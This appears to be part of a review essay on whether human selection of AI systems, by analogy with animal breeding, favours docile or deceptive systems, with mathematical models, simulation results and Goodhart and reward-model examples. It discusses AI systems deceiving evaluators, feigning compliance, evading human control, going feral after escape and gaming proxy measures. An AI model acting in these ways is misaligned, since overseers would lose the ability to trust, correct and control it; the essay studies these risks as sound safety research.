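In their July 2026 reply, Müller and colleagues argue that breeders see only outward behaviour, which can hide rare catastrophic failures. Boudry and Friederich quote Darwin describing a similar limitation in animal breeding, where man can act only on "external and visible characters".

Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, accepts that AI breeders will probably be in this position and that it is "not without risk". But dog breeders were in the same position for millennia, selecting the dogs they liked without knowing anything about the underlying genetics.

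Dog breeders' ignorance did little harm partly because each mistake was small. A vicious dog may bite a few people before its owner puts it down, but a fault in an AI model is present in every copy. The earlier example was a system that fails disastrously once in 100,000 tasks and will probably pass its trial. If customers then give copies of it ten million tasks a day, the copies will fail about 100 times a day. If each failure loses one customer some money, the developer will soon notice and retrain the model, much as Boudry would expect, but if a single failure can black out a region, the developer will notice only after the damage is done.

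Unlike a dog, an AI system might know what its breeder is looking for. Boudry and Friederich agree that a selfish system with situational awareness would try to subvert its own domestication, but they object that this explanation of selfishness assumes a selfish system to begin with. For the process to be Darwinian, deception would have to build up over many generations without the designers ever noticing and selecting against it, and Boudry and Friederich know of no compelling reason to expect that. Boudry adds that AI companies retrain models that appear deceptive, which makes deception a disadvantage.

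The objection works against accounts in which a system starts out hiding selfish motives, but deception can spread even if no program starts with such motives. Harris considers a case in which genuine ability and deceiving human evaluators both add to a program's fitness. Selection then favours both, even though people decide which programs get computing power. Deception can spread this way as long as some programs mislead evaluators more than others and their descendants do the same. Retraining would counteract this only to the extent that developers can detect the deception. Lo and Zhao likewise warn that a system might respond to human control by merely appearing aligned.

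Harris suggests allocating computing power according to performance on well-defined computational tasks, because human judgement is easier to fool. That should work better for sorting data than for giving legal advice, where a good answer is hard to define. The model leaves out communication between AIs, and its programs can't adjust their design strategy in response to what people do. It shows that control over reproduction is not enough to prevent deception, but it doesn't provide an estimate of how much deception to expect in practice.

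### What selection acts on

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for work on nanotechnology, independently developed a similar case. In *The Resource Frame* (Drexler, 2026), he argues that selection in machine learning acts on parameters (a model's weights), architectures and training procedures rather than on whole systems that have to survive. An animal that dies leaves no more offspring, so evolution builds an animal's other traits on top of self-preservation. Training adjusts a model's weights to reduce its errors on a task, and nothing in that process rewards the model for continuing to exist.

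Training also uses a half-trained model's errors to adjust its weights, whereas a dead animal contributes nothing to the next generation. And there may be no lasting individual to preserve, since a single AI product might call on dozens of models, each running for only one task. Drexler concludes that AI systems don't acquire a basic survival drive by default, but accepts that they can learn goal-directed behaviour from human text or from the way people train them. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, also argues that language models lack such drives, because they produce outputs for others and take their goals from users' prompts.

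This is a good account of training, but selection also happens after training. Developers choose which finished models to release and build on, and customers choose which products to keep. These choices between whole systems can favour one that is hard to replace, whether or not it has any drive to survive. Drexler recognises that people choose systems for their usefulness and compares this to breeding domestic animals. So for whole systems, Drexler's case depends on the same assumption as Boudry and Friederich's, that people will select for the right things.

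Boudry uses Drexler's point to argue that language models don't deceive in the biological sense. A moth leaves more descendants if its wing markings fool predators, but a deployed model's propagation doesn't depend on whether it fools anyone. This is true of most individual conversations, but less obviously true over several releases if users give high ratings to convincing but false answers and developers build on the highest-rated models.

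Drexler also argues that the burden of proof falls on those who say intelligence itself is dangerous. They would have to show that every sufficiently capable system becomes a dangerous agent, and finding some capable designs that people can still steer would refute them. This is a sound reply to anyone who thinks disaster is inevitable, but it doesn't tell us whether developers will choose the steerable designs. They may not if other designs sell better.

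Drexler himself worries that AI will evolve to please people, with catastrophic consequences. Social media algorithms held people's attention, as their designers had selected them to do, and produced addiction and polarisation. An AI system could do similar damage while remaining docile, in the sense that it never resists correction.

### If AI systems go feral

The case for docility holds only while people control how AI systems reproduce. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that AI systems would probably come to seek dominance and resist being switched off if they competed for survival and resources over many generations without supervision. Boudry and Friederich can't rule out that somebody will set up such a contest deliberately, or that systems will escape through human error.

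Boudry and Friederich question whether AI systems that escaped human control would undergo blind selection. Intelligent systems might plan their own evolution, much as people now direct the evolution of crops and livestock. If so, selection might not push them towards selfishness the way it does in the wild. But people would no longer set the criteria, and a system could choose its successors with great foresight and no concern for human welfare. Boudry and Friederich accept that such scenarios should be taken seriously, though they don't regard them as natural selection.

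Escaped systems might also keep some of the habits they learned in training. In a comment on Boudry's first essay, one reader points out that feral dogs are still more likely to lick people than to bite them, because of the traits people selected in their ancestors. This protection might not last, since anyone with a copy of the weights could retrain the system, and later selection could favour less docile copies.

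In 2026 Boudry went further than the earlier paper, saying that AI systems will probably go feral at some point, by accident or because someone releases them on purpose. He agrees with the PNAS paper that imperfect control would favour systems that evade it, which would make feral systems very hard to eradicate. He expects a long arms race, as with computer viruses, and doubts that it would end in catastrophe, but he still supports the PNAS paper's proposal to ban the release of self-replicating AI agents.

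## The view that the outcome depends on what people reward

The arguments for and against expecting breeders to keep AI docile both depend on which behaviour people actually reward. Three papers from the second half of 2026 study this with mathematical models, in which selection can favour AI systems that help people or systems that neglect them, depending mainly on whether the helpful ones get a benefit their rivals don't.

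The models simplify a good deal. Every system has one parent, whereas developers can merge real AI systems. Helping people puts a system at a fixed disadvantage. The modeled systems don't plan ahead or try to change what people reward. None of the papers estimates its parameters from data on real AI systems, so the numbers below illustrate how the models work and aren't forecasts.

### Why dependence on people isn't enough

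Lo and Zhao show that needing people, which Butler thought would keep machines kind, isn't enough to make kindness spread.

Suppose one AI lineage spends a tenth of its resources on public health and a rival spends everything on copying itself. For every 100 copies the rival makes, the helpful lineage makes 90. Now suppose the health work makes people richer, and they build twice as many data centres. If both lineages can use the new data centres, the helpful lineage makes 180 copies while the rival makes 200. The helpful lineage is growing faster than before, but a benefit that all lineages share can't favour the one that produces it, so its size relative to the rival still falls by a tenth every generation. If the two start out equal, the helpful lineage is less than a tenth of the rival's size after 22 generations.

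Helping can spread if people direct their support at the systems that help. Suppose people reward a helpful copy with probability s and a self-directed copy (one that uses all its resources for its own replication) with probability 1 − s. Lo and Zhao find that selection favours helping all the time if

(2s − 1)B ≥ c

where B is the reward and c is the cost of helping, both as fractions of what a copy normally earns. They compare this to Hamilton's rule, with 2s − 1 in the place of relatedness. If helping costs 10% and people target their rewards with 90% accuracy, the reward has to be at least 12.5%.

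Customers already pay for useful assistants, so rewards of this size are plausible for much commercial work. They are less likely for help that nobody buys, such as taking extra care not to harm strangers.

### Helping as insurance

Lo and Zhao's main result is that selection can favor helping even if people don't reward it in ordinary times. Copies of a model share weights and infrastructure, so a single failure can disable all of them. If people then prefer to restore the copies that had been helping, helping works like insurance against such a failure. The table shows the average number of copies that each kind of copy leaves.

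| | Ordinary generation | Generation with a shared failure |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful copy | m(1 − c) | s·h_H + h_A |
| Self-directed copy | m | (1 − s)·h_H + h_A |

Here m is what a self-directed copy leaves in ordinary times, h_H is what a copy gains if people restore it, and h_A is what it can restore without them. A shared failure happens with probability p in each generation. The inherited trait is the share of a lineage's copies that help.

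Growth compounds, so one near-wipeout can cancel many good generations. Suppose failures occur in 5% of generations, copies that help people leave 10% fewer copies in each ordinary generation, people never restore the wrong copies, and AI can't restore itself. A lineage with no helping copies dies out at the first failure. If every copy helps, the lineage loses 10% in every ordinary generation. If half of them help, it loses only 5% but recovers half as many copies after a failure. Over 100 generations with five failures, the lineage in which half the copies help ends up about 5 times as large as the one in which all do, and about 62 times as large as one in which a tenth do.

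The share that grows fastest in the long run is

f* = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/(2s − 1) − (1 − p)(h_A/h_H)/(2s − 1)

or 0 if this is negative and 1 if it exceeds 1. The first term is the value of the insurance. The second subtracts for human help that goes to self-directed copies by mistake, and the third for the lineage's ability to restore itself. If either deduction is too large, selection favours no helping at all, which gives the model its two thresholds. The table shows them for failures that strike 2% of the time and a 10% cost of helping.

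| Accuracy of human targeting | Helpful share if AI can't restore itself | Self-restoration, relative to human restoration, at which helping disappears |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 95% | 15% | 13% |
| 90% | 8% | 6% |
| 85% | 0 | none needed |

The minimum accuracy in this example is about 85.5%. Even above that, helping disappears once AI can do enough of its own repairs. A fifth of what people can do is enough, even if people's targeting is perfect.

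These results assume that copies act independently, so some can help while others don't. Lo and Zhao also consider a lineage whose copies all do the same thing in each generation. With the same numbers and perfect targeting, full helping is worthwhile under their formula for that case only if AI's capacity to restore itself is below about 0.6% of people's. Copies of one model running the same prompt may well act alike, so the 20% threshold could be much too high.

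### How the incentive can disappear

Lo and Zhao describe three ways in which AI lineages could stop benefiting from helping people.

**Self-repair.** A lineage can also spend resources on its own ability to recover. Self-repair and helping protect against the same failures, so selection favours whichever yields more restoration per unit of resources. With 95% accuracy, a 10% cost and h_H equal to 1, helping yields 9 units of restoration per unit of resources. Once self-repair yields more than that, the favoured amount of helping drops abruptly to zero.

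**Dilution.** If people can restore only a limited number of systems, each system gets less help from people as the AI population grows. Helping can then disappear even if the technology and the accuracy of human targeting stay the same.

**Free riding.** Working out which systems deserve support takes effort, but everyone benefits from the better behaviour that results. Lo and Zhao treat careful targeting of support as an inherited trait, and find that selection among people eliminates it if its benefits are fully shared. This is the least convincing of the three, because societies can fund a regulator through taxes instead of relying on selection to favour careful people.

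Even if some helping survives, it may not be enough. Lo and Zhao add a human population that grows faster when AI systems help and more slowly, or not at all, when they don't. They ran 1,000 simulations that differed only in when shared failures struck. In 52% of them, helping reached the level people needed within ten human generations. More failures early on could be good for people, because they held back the AI population while the human one grew.

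In that simulation, AI could restore itself without people. If it can't, AI can't drive people to extinction in the model, because a shrinking human population would leave it unable to recover from failures. But the model assumes how much harm self-directed systems do, without explaining how they would do it.

Lo and Zhao also tried 400,000 random combinations of parameters in which AI couldn't restore itself. Selection favoured some helping in 8% of them and enough help for people in 2.4%. Adding a reward in ordinary times worth 20% of a copy's normal earnings raised the 2.4% to 36%. They chose the parameter ranges for illustration, so these percentages aren't probabilities. Still, the comparison suggests that regularly rewarding good behaviour is more dependable than rescuing well-behaved systems after a disaster.

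### Why a harsher penalty can backfire

In another part of the model, which leaves out shared failures and rewards, people can punish systems. When evaluators judge a system to be self-directed, they cut its copies by a fraction π, but they misjudge a fraction ε of systems. A system can ignore the penalty, comply by actually helping people, feign compliance and lose c_D, or evade human control altogether and lose c_E. Feigning and evading always succeed.

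Suppose that, before any penalty, complying reduces the number of copies a system leaves by 10%, feigning compliance by 15% and evading by 20%, and that evaluators misjudge one system in ten. The table shows how many copies each response leaves, as a fraction of the number a self-directed system would leave without a penalty.

| Response | Formula | π = 0.1 | π = 0.3 | π = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
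| Self-direction | 1 − (1 − ε)π | **0.910** | 0.730 | 0.190 |
| Compliance | (1 − c)(1 − επ) | 0.891 | **0.873** | 0.819 |
| Feigned compliance | 1 − c_D | 0.850 | 0.850 | **0.850** |
| Evasion | 1 − c_E | 0.800 | 0.800 | 0.800 |

Real compliance beats self-direction when 0.9(1 − 0.1π) > 1 − 0.9π, which means π must be above about 0.123. It beats feigned compliance when 0.9(1 − 0.1π) > 0.85, which means π must be below about 0.556. Selection therefore favours real compliance only when π is between those two values.

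A harsher penalty backfires because evaluators sometimes punish systems that comply. At π = 0.9, a compliant system loses 9% of its copies on average to mistaken punishment, on top of the 10% it loses by helping. A system that feigns compliance loses 15% however harsh the penalty is, so feigning becomes the better strategy.

The upper limit is sensitive to the assumed numbers. It would disappear if evaluators misjudged only 5% of systems instead of 10%, or if feigning compliance lowered a system's payoff by 20%. Compliance would then be the best response even at the maximum penalty. But if feigning lowered the payoff by less than about 11%, no penalty would make compliance the best response. So people would do better to improve their evaluations and make deception harder than to increase the punishment.

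This example also qualifies Müller and colleagues' claim that imperfect control selects most strongly for escape. Control is imperfect throughout, yet selection still favors compliance across a wide range of penalties because escaping takes a lot of effort. That advantage could shrink if systems got better at escaping or feigning compliance, but the model rules this out by keeping the effort each takes fixed.

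Compliance may not last once the penalties end. Suppose that people then support helpful and self-directed systems equally, that helping leaves a system with 5% fewer successors, and that 50 AI generations pass in one human generation. If failures are rare, the ratio of fully helpful systems to self-directed ones falls to about 8% of its initial value over that time.

### Why the fastest-growing lineage is often wrong

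*Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) studies an agent that sometimes has to choose between finishing a task and following a rule. For example, a user might urgently ask an assistant for a document that the user may not be authorised to see. Suppose the environment rewards finishing the task in 80% of generations and following the rule in the other 20%. Within a generation, the same choice is rewarded for every copy, and copies that made the other choice leave no descendants.

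An agent that always finishes the task is right 80% of the time, more often than an agent with any other policy. But a lineage of such agents dies out the first time the environment rewards following the rule instead. A lineage grows fastest when 80% of its copies finish the task and 20% follow the rule, even though its copies are then right only 68% of the time on average (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2).

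For example, if eight of ten generations reward the task, the 80/20 lineage ends up with 0.67% of the copies it would have if every copy had always been right (0.8⁸ × 0.2²). A 90/10 lineage ends up with 0.43% and a 50/50 lineage with 0.10%.

Selection therefore reproduces people's inconsistency. If people reward rule-breaking in 80% of cases, the fastest-growing lineage breaks the rule in 80% of cases. It never breaks the rule in the kinds of situations where people never reward breaking it.

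This matching depends on two strong assumptions. The first is that all copies face the same verdict. If each customer judged their own copy independently, always finishing the task would be best for the lineage as well. If all copies shared a verdict half the time, the best share would be 88%. The second assumption is that a wrong choice leaves no copies at all. If refusing a task that people wanted done only halved a copy's descendants, always following the rule would be best whenever people rewarded finishing the task no more than half the time.

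### How later training can undo good conduct

Brennan and colleagues also consider an agent that learns from experience how often to follow a rule. It keeps a count of which action the environment has rewarded in each kind of situation. If it has seen n_H cases that rewarded the rule, followed by n cases that rewarded the task, it breaks the rule with probability

(1 + n) / (2 + n_H + n)

assuming it began with no preference. After 100 cases that rewarded the rule, this probability is about 1%. Now suppose that developers train the agent further in an environment that scores only whether it finishes the task. It takes another 100 cases for the probability to reach 50%, so in one sense the agent's good conduct is durable.

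The first violation usually comes much sooner. An evaluator who checks one copy's decision in each case will more likely than not see a violation within 12 cases.

| Earlier cases that rewarded the rule | Task-only cases until the agent breaks the rule half the time | Task-only cases until a first violation is more likely than not |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 4 |
| 100 | 100 | 12 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 37 |

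With a hundred times as much good training, the first violation takes less than ten times as long to appear. Running many copies makes it appear sooner. After 1,000 cases of good training, a first violation becomes more likely than not within about 37 further cases for a single copy, but within about 4 if 100 copies act independently and someone checks them all.

An agent that gradually forgets its earlier training does worse. If each new case moves its behaviour a tenth of the way towards whatever the environment just rewarded, seven task-only cases in a row will make it break the rule at least half the time, however much good training came before.

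Brennan and colleagues found a similar pattern in small neural networks. Before the task-only training, they trained the networks on about 139 simulated verdicts for each situation, drawn at random from a formula for how often people would reward the task. Networks that learned to predict the verdicts and kept training on their whole history broke rules about 12% of the time after 21 task-only cases per situation, while networks that trained only on the newest case broke them more than 97% of the time after 3.5 such cases. This suggests developers could protect good conduct by mixing earlier examples into later training. But the networks' input was little more than two numbers describing each situation, and Brennan and colleagues have proposed but not run a test on language models.

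Developers could instead build in an absolute prohibition. In the model, later training can't undo the prohibition, but a lineage with a mistaken one dies out. If people reward the forbidden action 5% of the time, the lineage lasts 20 cases on average. It is also unclear whether developers can give a language model an absolute prohibition, since an instruction to refuse doesn't guarantee refusal.

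### Whether AI systems could police each other

Chassang (2026), in *Interactive Alignment*, considers a future in which people can control AI only by writing its initial instructions. Agents run farms that grow either barley or hops, and must trade with each other to make beer. Each then decides how much beer to give to people and how much to invest in taking over other farms. New farms inherit their parent's "constitution", a short list of principles. Giving beer to people slows a farm's expansion, so selection works against generosity unless other agents enforce it.

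Agents can enforce sharing by refusing to trade with those that don't share. But once everyone shares, an agent loses nothing if it stops enforcing, so enforcement can decay and selfish agents can then spread. Adding a rule against trading with non-enforcers leaves the same problem, because nobody punishes agents that drop the new rule. Chassang shows that any finite series of such rules can fail this way, starting with the last one added. A rule avoids this weakness if it also tells agents to refuse to trade with anyone who lacks that same rule. Any single kind of rare deviant then finds almost nobody to trade with and dies out.

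This protection fails if new deviants keep appearing. Suppose enforcers give away half their beer and refuse to trade with selfish agents. Selfish agents then grow faster once they make up more than a third of the population, whereas enforcers need more than two thirds. Chance is therefore more likely to tip the population towards selfishness than back. With only ten farms and very rare mutations, the population consists of enforcers about 0.2% of the time in the long run, and even less with more farms.

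Chassang's solution is a "pragmatic" enforcer, which shares and enforces only when enough others do. If agents can only be pragmatic or selfish, then under certain conditions the whole population is pragmatic at least half the time. The drawback of this resilience is that people get nothing from pragmatic agents while those agents are in the minority.

Chassang then tested the idea with language-model agents, using OpenAI's gpt-6-luna to make every decision. Each run had 100 farms and lasted 100 rounds, with 40 farms replaced per round. After every round the model revised each farm's constitution, and in a quarter of cases it first rewrote one principle from scratch. The table gives averages over ten runs for each initial constitution.

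| Initial constitution | Share of beer going to people | Total beer going to people | Successful trades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share, trade with anyone | 13.9% | 2,371 | 99% |
| Also refuse agents that don't share | 21.6% | 3,412 | 92% |
| Also refuse agents that don't enforce | 26.7% | 3,472 | 76% |
| Pragmatic version | 33.0% | 4,334 | 77% |

Enforcement helped, but agents became less generous over time in all four cases. Under the first three constitutions, agents were supposed to give people at least half their beer, but by the last 20 rounds people got only about 6% of it. The strict enforcers in the third row gave people a larger share than those in the second but hardly any more beer, because they turned down so many trades that total production fell.

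It is hard to tell how much of the decline selection caused. The revisions pushed agents to record which seeds grew best, and a constitution could hold only ten principles, so commitments to people might have weakened even if generous farms had expanded as fast as selfish ones. Chassang also chose high rates of turnover and rewriting to keep the simulations cheap, so the speed of the decline is a poor guide to real systems.

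All three kinds of enforcement require agents to know each other's principles before they trade. An agent that could show its partners one constitution and act on another would get the benefits of trade without sharing anything, much like the systems that feign compliance in Lo and Zhao's model.

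## How repeated selection on a stand-in measure departs from the aim

People who select on a proxy can miss their aim even when no system hides anything. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about British monetary policy in 1975, is the saying that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Taken literally, this is too strong, because a proxy can become a worse guide to what people want and still be well worth selecting on.

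### Picking the best of many

Suppose a developer has 100 versions of a system. Their scores on a test and their true value to users each follow a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The correlation between score and true value is 0.5. The developer keeps the version with the highest score, which averages about 2.5. For each score, the expected true value is

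E(true value | score) = ρ × score

where ρ is the correlation. The winner's true value therefore averages about 1.25, half of what its score suggests.

| Versions tested | Winner's average score | Winner's average true value |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.77 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.25 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.62 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 1.93 |

A developer who takes the winner's score at face value will overestimate its true value, and the overestimate grows with the number of versions to choose from. But the true value still rises in every row. With 100 versions, the winner is worse than the average version only about 8% of the time.

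The shortfall arises because a high score is partly luck. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) proves a general version of this result. If the proxy is the true value plus independent noise, and both follow bell curves, selection raises the true value and the noise in proportion to their variances, so the true value always rises with the proxy. This result depends on the bell curves. If a few versions get enormous scores for reasons unrelated to their value, the winner among many will usually be one of those, and its true value can fall back towards the average.

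### What it takes for selection to do harm

Selecting on a noisy score wastes effort but doesn't by itself make systems worse. For the true value to fall, at least one further condition has to hold:

- Something else that people value, such as controllability, is negatively correlated with the proxy.
- The correlation between proxy and true value breaks down at extreme scores. Longer answers may be better up to a page and worse after that.
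- Some variants game the measure, which means they raise their scores without doing what the score is supposed to reflect. This spreads only if gaming is cheaper than real improvement, as in the case of penalties so harsh that feigned compliance pays.

Gao and colleagues use a classification by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant, who call the breakdown at high scores "extremal" Goodhart and deliberate manipulation "adversarial" Goodhart. Another category, "causal" Goodhart, covers cases where proxy and value share a cause. For example, length correlates with quality because informative answers tend to be both long and good, but selecting for length can produce padding. In experiments, causal Goodhart looks much like noise, since the score rises more than the value does.

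### Side effects on other traits

Animal breeders have a standard way to calculate what selection on one trait does to another. They start from the breeder's equation:

R = h²S

S is the selection differential, which is how far the chosen parents' average exceeds the population average. R is the response, which is how far the next generation's average exceeds it. The heritability, h², is the share of the variation in a trait that comes from heritable differences. If a breeder keeps the best fifth of a population, those animals average about 1.4 standard deviations above the population mean. With a heritability of 0.25, their offspring average about 0.35 above it, because the rest of the parents' advantage came from food, luck and other things they can't pass on.

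The correlated response is the change in a second trait, Y, when breeders select only on a first trait, X:

CR = i · h_X · h_Y · r_G · σ_Y

Here i is the selection differential in standard deviations, h_X and h_Y are the square roots of the two heritabilities, r_G is the genetic correlation between the traits, and σ_Y is the standard deviation of Y. *Genetic Parameters of Methane Emission, Feed Efficiency, Feeding Behaviour, and Growth Traits* uses an equivalent formula to predict how selecting beef cattle on methane emissions would change their feeding and growth.

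The formula can be applied to the earlier example of benchmark scores (X) and controllability (Y), this time with imperfect inheritance. Suppose developers keep the best fifth each generation (i = 1.4), h is 0.5 for both traits, r_G is −0.3 and σ_Y is 1. The correlated response is 1.4 × 0.5 × 0.5 × (−0.3), or about −0.1 standard deviations per generation. After 20 generations, controllability has fallen by 2.1 standard deviations while the benchmark score has risen by 7, so anyone who looks only at the score would conclude that selection had worked very well.

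Software can be copied more faithfully than animals reproduce, which can speed up the side effect. If all the variation in both traits were inherited, h would be 1 and the decline would be 0.42 per generation, reaching 2.1 in five generations instead of 20. Real test scores also depend on chance in the questions and in each run, so their heritability would be below 1.

The 20-generation figure assumes that the variances and the correlation stay the same, which they usually don't. Walsh's lecture notes *Univariate and Multivariate Selection* (2016) explain that the starting variances are good enough for predicting a few generations but have essentially no predictive power in the long run. Selection reduces variation, which would slow the decline.

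Selection can also make the correlation worse. According to *Breeding Dairy Cattle for Female Fertility and Production*, the geneticist Douglas Falconer noted in 1960 that selecting on several traits together should create negative correlations between them. Genes that improve every trait spread first and soon stop varying, so the remaining variation comes from genes that improve one trait at the expense of another. Similarly, AI developers could quickly adopt any change that makes a model both more capable and easier to correct, leaving only changes that trade one against the other. A weak or absent correlation among today's models is therefore only limited reassurance about later generations.

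Side effects of this kind are normal in breeding. Bohren, Hill and Robertson (1966), in *Some observations on asymmetrical correlated responses to selection*, wrote that selecting on one character almost always changes others. But it can be hard to prove that a particular decline is a side effect. Fertility in American Holstein cows fell during the 40 years after 1964, while breeders selected mainly for milk. *Genome changes due to artificial selection in U.S. Holstein cattle* found signs of selection in 234 regions of the genome, 125 of which contained or lay near genes with known roles in fertility. This is consistent with a side effect of breeding for milk, but *Identification of loci associated with conception rate in primiparous Holstein cows* found only small correlations between fertility and milk yield in its sample, none clearly different from zero. It describes a continuing debate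 over whether the genes that increase milk yield harmed fertility or breeders merely neglected fertility.

The decline in cow fertility lasted until 2003, when breeders added fertility to the indexes they use to choose animals. Norwegian breeders had done so in 1972. Adding the neglected trait to the score is the obvious remedy for a harmful side effect, but it works only if people know which trait they are neglecting and can measure it. Breeders can measure fertility by counting calves, but AI developers have no equally simple way to measure how a system would behave if it thought nobody was watching.

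### Hens and quail in shared cages

A measure can also miss harm one individual does to another. Hens in shared cages peck and sometimes kill each other, so the number of eggs a hen lays depends partly on her cage mates.

*Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages* (Muir, 1996) describes an experiment that began in 1982 with a line of White Leghorns. Muir caged each family of hens with the same father together, then kept or rejected the family as a whole. Annual mortality fell from 68% in the second generation to 8.8% in the sixth. Average survival rose from 169 to 348 days a year, and eggs per hen housed rose from 91 to 237. Most of the improvement in survival came by the third generation.

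For comparison, Muir kept unselected hens in single-bird cages, where 9.1% died each year. By the sixth generation, the selected hens were dying at about the same rate in shared cages. Muir concluded that farmers might no longer need to trim hens' beaks.

Accounts of this work often stress the effect of selecting individual hens. *Shifting the Level of Selection in Science* explains that the most productive hens in a coop are also the nastiest, so breeding from the best individual layers can reduce total egg production. The 1996 figures don't show this reduction, because they compare group-selected hens with unselected ones. Muir, Bijma and Schinckel (2013) write in *Multilevel selection with kin and non-kin groups, experimental results with Japanese quail* that selecting individual hens from the same base population had made survival worse, but they give no figures.

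*Interaction of direct and social genetic effects with feeding regime* provides better numbers for individual selection, from an experiment in which researchers selected two lines of quail for weight at six weeks. In one line they considered only a bird's genetic effect on its own weight, and in the other they also considered its effect on its cage mates. After 23 cycles of selection, birds in the first line were no heavier, and deaths had risen by 0.32 per hatch. Birds in the second line had gained 0.52 grams per hatch.

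The reason is easiest to see from a formula. If breeders choose birds by their own weight and house them with unrelated birds, the change in average weight is proportional to

σ²_D + (n − 1)σ_DS

where σ²_D is the genetic variance in birds' effects on their own weight, n is the number of birds in a cage, and σ_DS is the covariance between a bird's effect on its own weight and its effect on each cage mate's. Muir and colleagues put σ²_D at 24.6 and σ_DS at −1.2 for quail in cages of 16. The social term is then 15 × (−1.2), or −18, so damage to cage mates cancels 73% of the gain. If the covariance were below about −1.64, selecting the heaviest birds would make the average bird lighter.

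This also explains how a small harm can matter so much. A heavy bird does very little harm to each cage mate, but it has 15 of them. In their own experiment, Muir and colleagues varied only the housing, not the method of choosing birds. Quail housed with relatives gained 1.30 grams per cycle and had 6.6% mortality, compared with 0.13 grams and 8.5% for quail housed with unrelated birds. When relatives lived together, an aggressive family suffered from its own aggression, which made its birds less likely to be selected.

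The same problem could arise among AI agents that share a budget of computing power. An agent that takes more than its share may get a higher score while the other agents get less done, and a developer who copies the highest-scoring agents will then end up with more agents that do this. Scoring each team as a whole would correct this, but it would not protect people outside the team.

### Laboratories that publish more

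Scientific laboratories provide an example in which the measure is the number of papers published. Smaldino and McElreath (2016), in *The natural selection of bad science*, simulated 100 laboratories that test hypotheses, of which 10% are true. Each laboratory has a power, W, the probability that it detects a true effect, and an effort, e, between 1 and 100. Its false-positive rate is

α = W / (1 + (1 − W)e)

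and the probability that it starts a new study in any time step is 1 − 0.2 log₁₀ e. Careful laboratories therefore make fewer mistakes but do fewer studies. Journals accept every positive result on a new hypothesis and no negative ones.

In each time step of Smaldino and McElreath's simulation, one laboratory closes and another founds a successor, which inherits the founder's methods with occasional small changes. The founder is the laboratory with the most accumulated credit for publications among ten drawn at random. When they held statistical power at 0.8 and let effort evolve over a million time steps, effort collapsed.

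The table follows from their formulas, for a laboratory that does no replications.

| | Initial effort (75) | Minimum effort (1) |
|---|---|---|
| Studies per 100 time steps | 62.5 | 100 |
| False-positive rate | 5% | 67% |
| Papers per 100 time steps | 7.8 | 68 |
| Papers reporting a true effect | 5 | 8 |
| Papers reporting a false effect | 2.8 | 60 |

In the model, a careless laboratory publishes almost nine times as many papers as a careful one. It also reports more true effects, because it does more studies. But 88% of its papers are wrong, compared with 36% at the start, and readers can't tell which. No laboratory cheats or responds to incentives, but the careless ones leave more successors.

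Smaldino and McElreath then tried to stop the decline with replication. Replications accounted for up to half of all studies, and the penalty for a failed one was 100 times the value of a paper. Effort fell more slowly but still reached its minimum. The heavy penalty can make careless laboratories worse off on average, but the few that are lucky enough never to be caught have the best records. Since the best of ten laboratories reproduces in the simulation, these lucky few matter more than the average. A developer who builds only on the top-scoring model faces the same difficulty, because an audit that lowers the average score of models that game the measure may still leave one of them at the top.

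*Replication of the natural selection of bad science* (Kohrt, Smaldino and colleagues, 2023) reports a version of this model rewritten from the published description without looking at the original code. The new version reproduced the fall in effort and a final false-positive rate of 0.67, and it also revealed a coding error. In the corrected model, laboratories that could evolve their own rate of replication went through a period of doing almost nothing but replication, because journals accepted every replication. Once effort had fallen far enough, careless new research brought greater rewards and replication declined again.

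The result depends on what the laboratories can do. Stewart and Plotkin (2020), in *The natural selection of good science*, let laboratories spend effort on theory to find hypotheses that are more likely to be true. This led to better science, even under pressure to publish. So selection for publications needn't ruin research if laboratories can publish more by doing better work. Barnett, Zardo and Graves (2018), in *Randomly auditing research labs could be an affordable way*, reproduced the original decline and simulated random audits as a remedy.

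Evidence from real science is weaker. Smaldino and McElreath collected 44 reviews of statistical power in the social and behavioural sciences from 1960 to 2011. On average, studies had a 24% chance of detecting a small effect, with no sign of improvement over that period. Selection for number of publications would explain why such a well-known fault persisted, but so would poor training in statistics.

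### Reward models

In AI, the most carefully measured case of a proxy failing at high scores involves reward models, which are neural networks that predict which of two answers people would prefer. Developers use them to train chatbots because asking people about every answer would cost too much.

Gao and colleagues measured what happens when developers optimize too hard for such a proxy. Because human judgements are expensive, they used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges. They trained smaller proxy models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on its judgements. They then selected answers using the proxy and scored them with the gold model. Both scores rose at first, but eventually the gold score fell while the proxy score kept rising.

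In one method, "best-of-n", the proxy picks the best of n answers. For this method the gold score followed the formula

R(d) = d(α − βd)

Here d measures how far the chosen answers have moved from the original model's typical output. It is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The constants α and β depend on the quality of the proxy. The gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. Beyond that point, the chosen answers are worse than random ones from the original model.

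For example, if α is 1 and β is 0.25, the gold score peaks at d = 2, which corresponds to picking the best of about 150 answers. It returns to zero at d = 4, or the best of about 24 million. Nobody generates 24 million answers to one question, but repeated selection can be just as strict, since keeping one candidate in 30 five times in a row also keeps about one in 24 million.

Noise alone can't produce this curve, because under the bell-curve assumptions the true value would keep rising. Gao and colleagues think the main cause is that the chosen answers move outside the range of examples the proxy was trained on. They had seen chatbots give very long answers where people wanted short ones, apparently because length had signaled quality in the training data. Proxies with more parameters or more training data lost less true value at high scores, though those trained on fewer than about 2,000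 comparisons learned almost nothing.

For reinforcement learning, in which the chatbot itself changes to earn higher scores, the formula is d(α − β log d). Developers can improve on this result by collecting fresh judgements and training a new proxy as they go. Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting the chatbot's training into k such rounds should add βd log k to the final gold score. They didn't test this prediction, which assumes that each new proxy is as good as the last.

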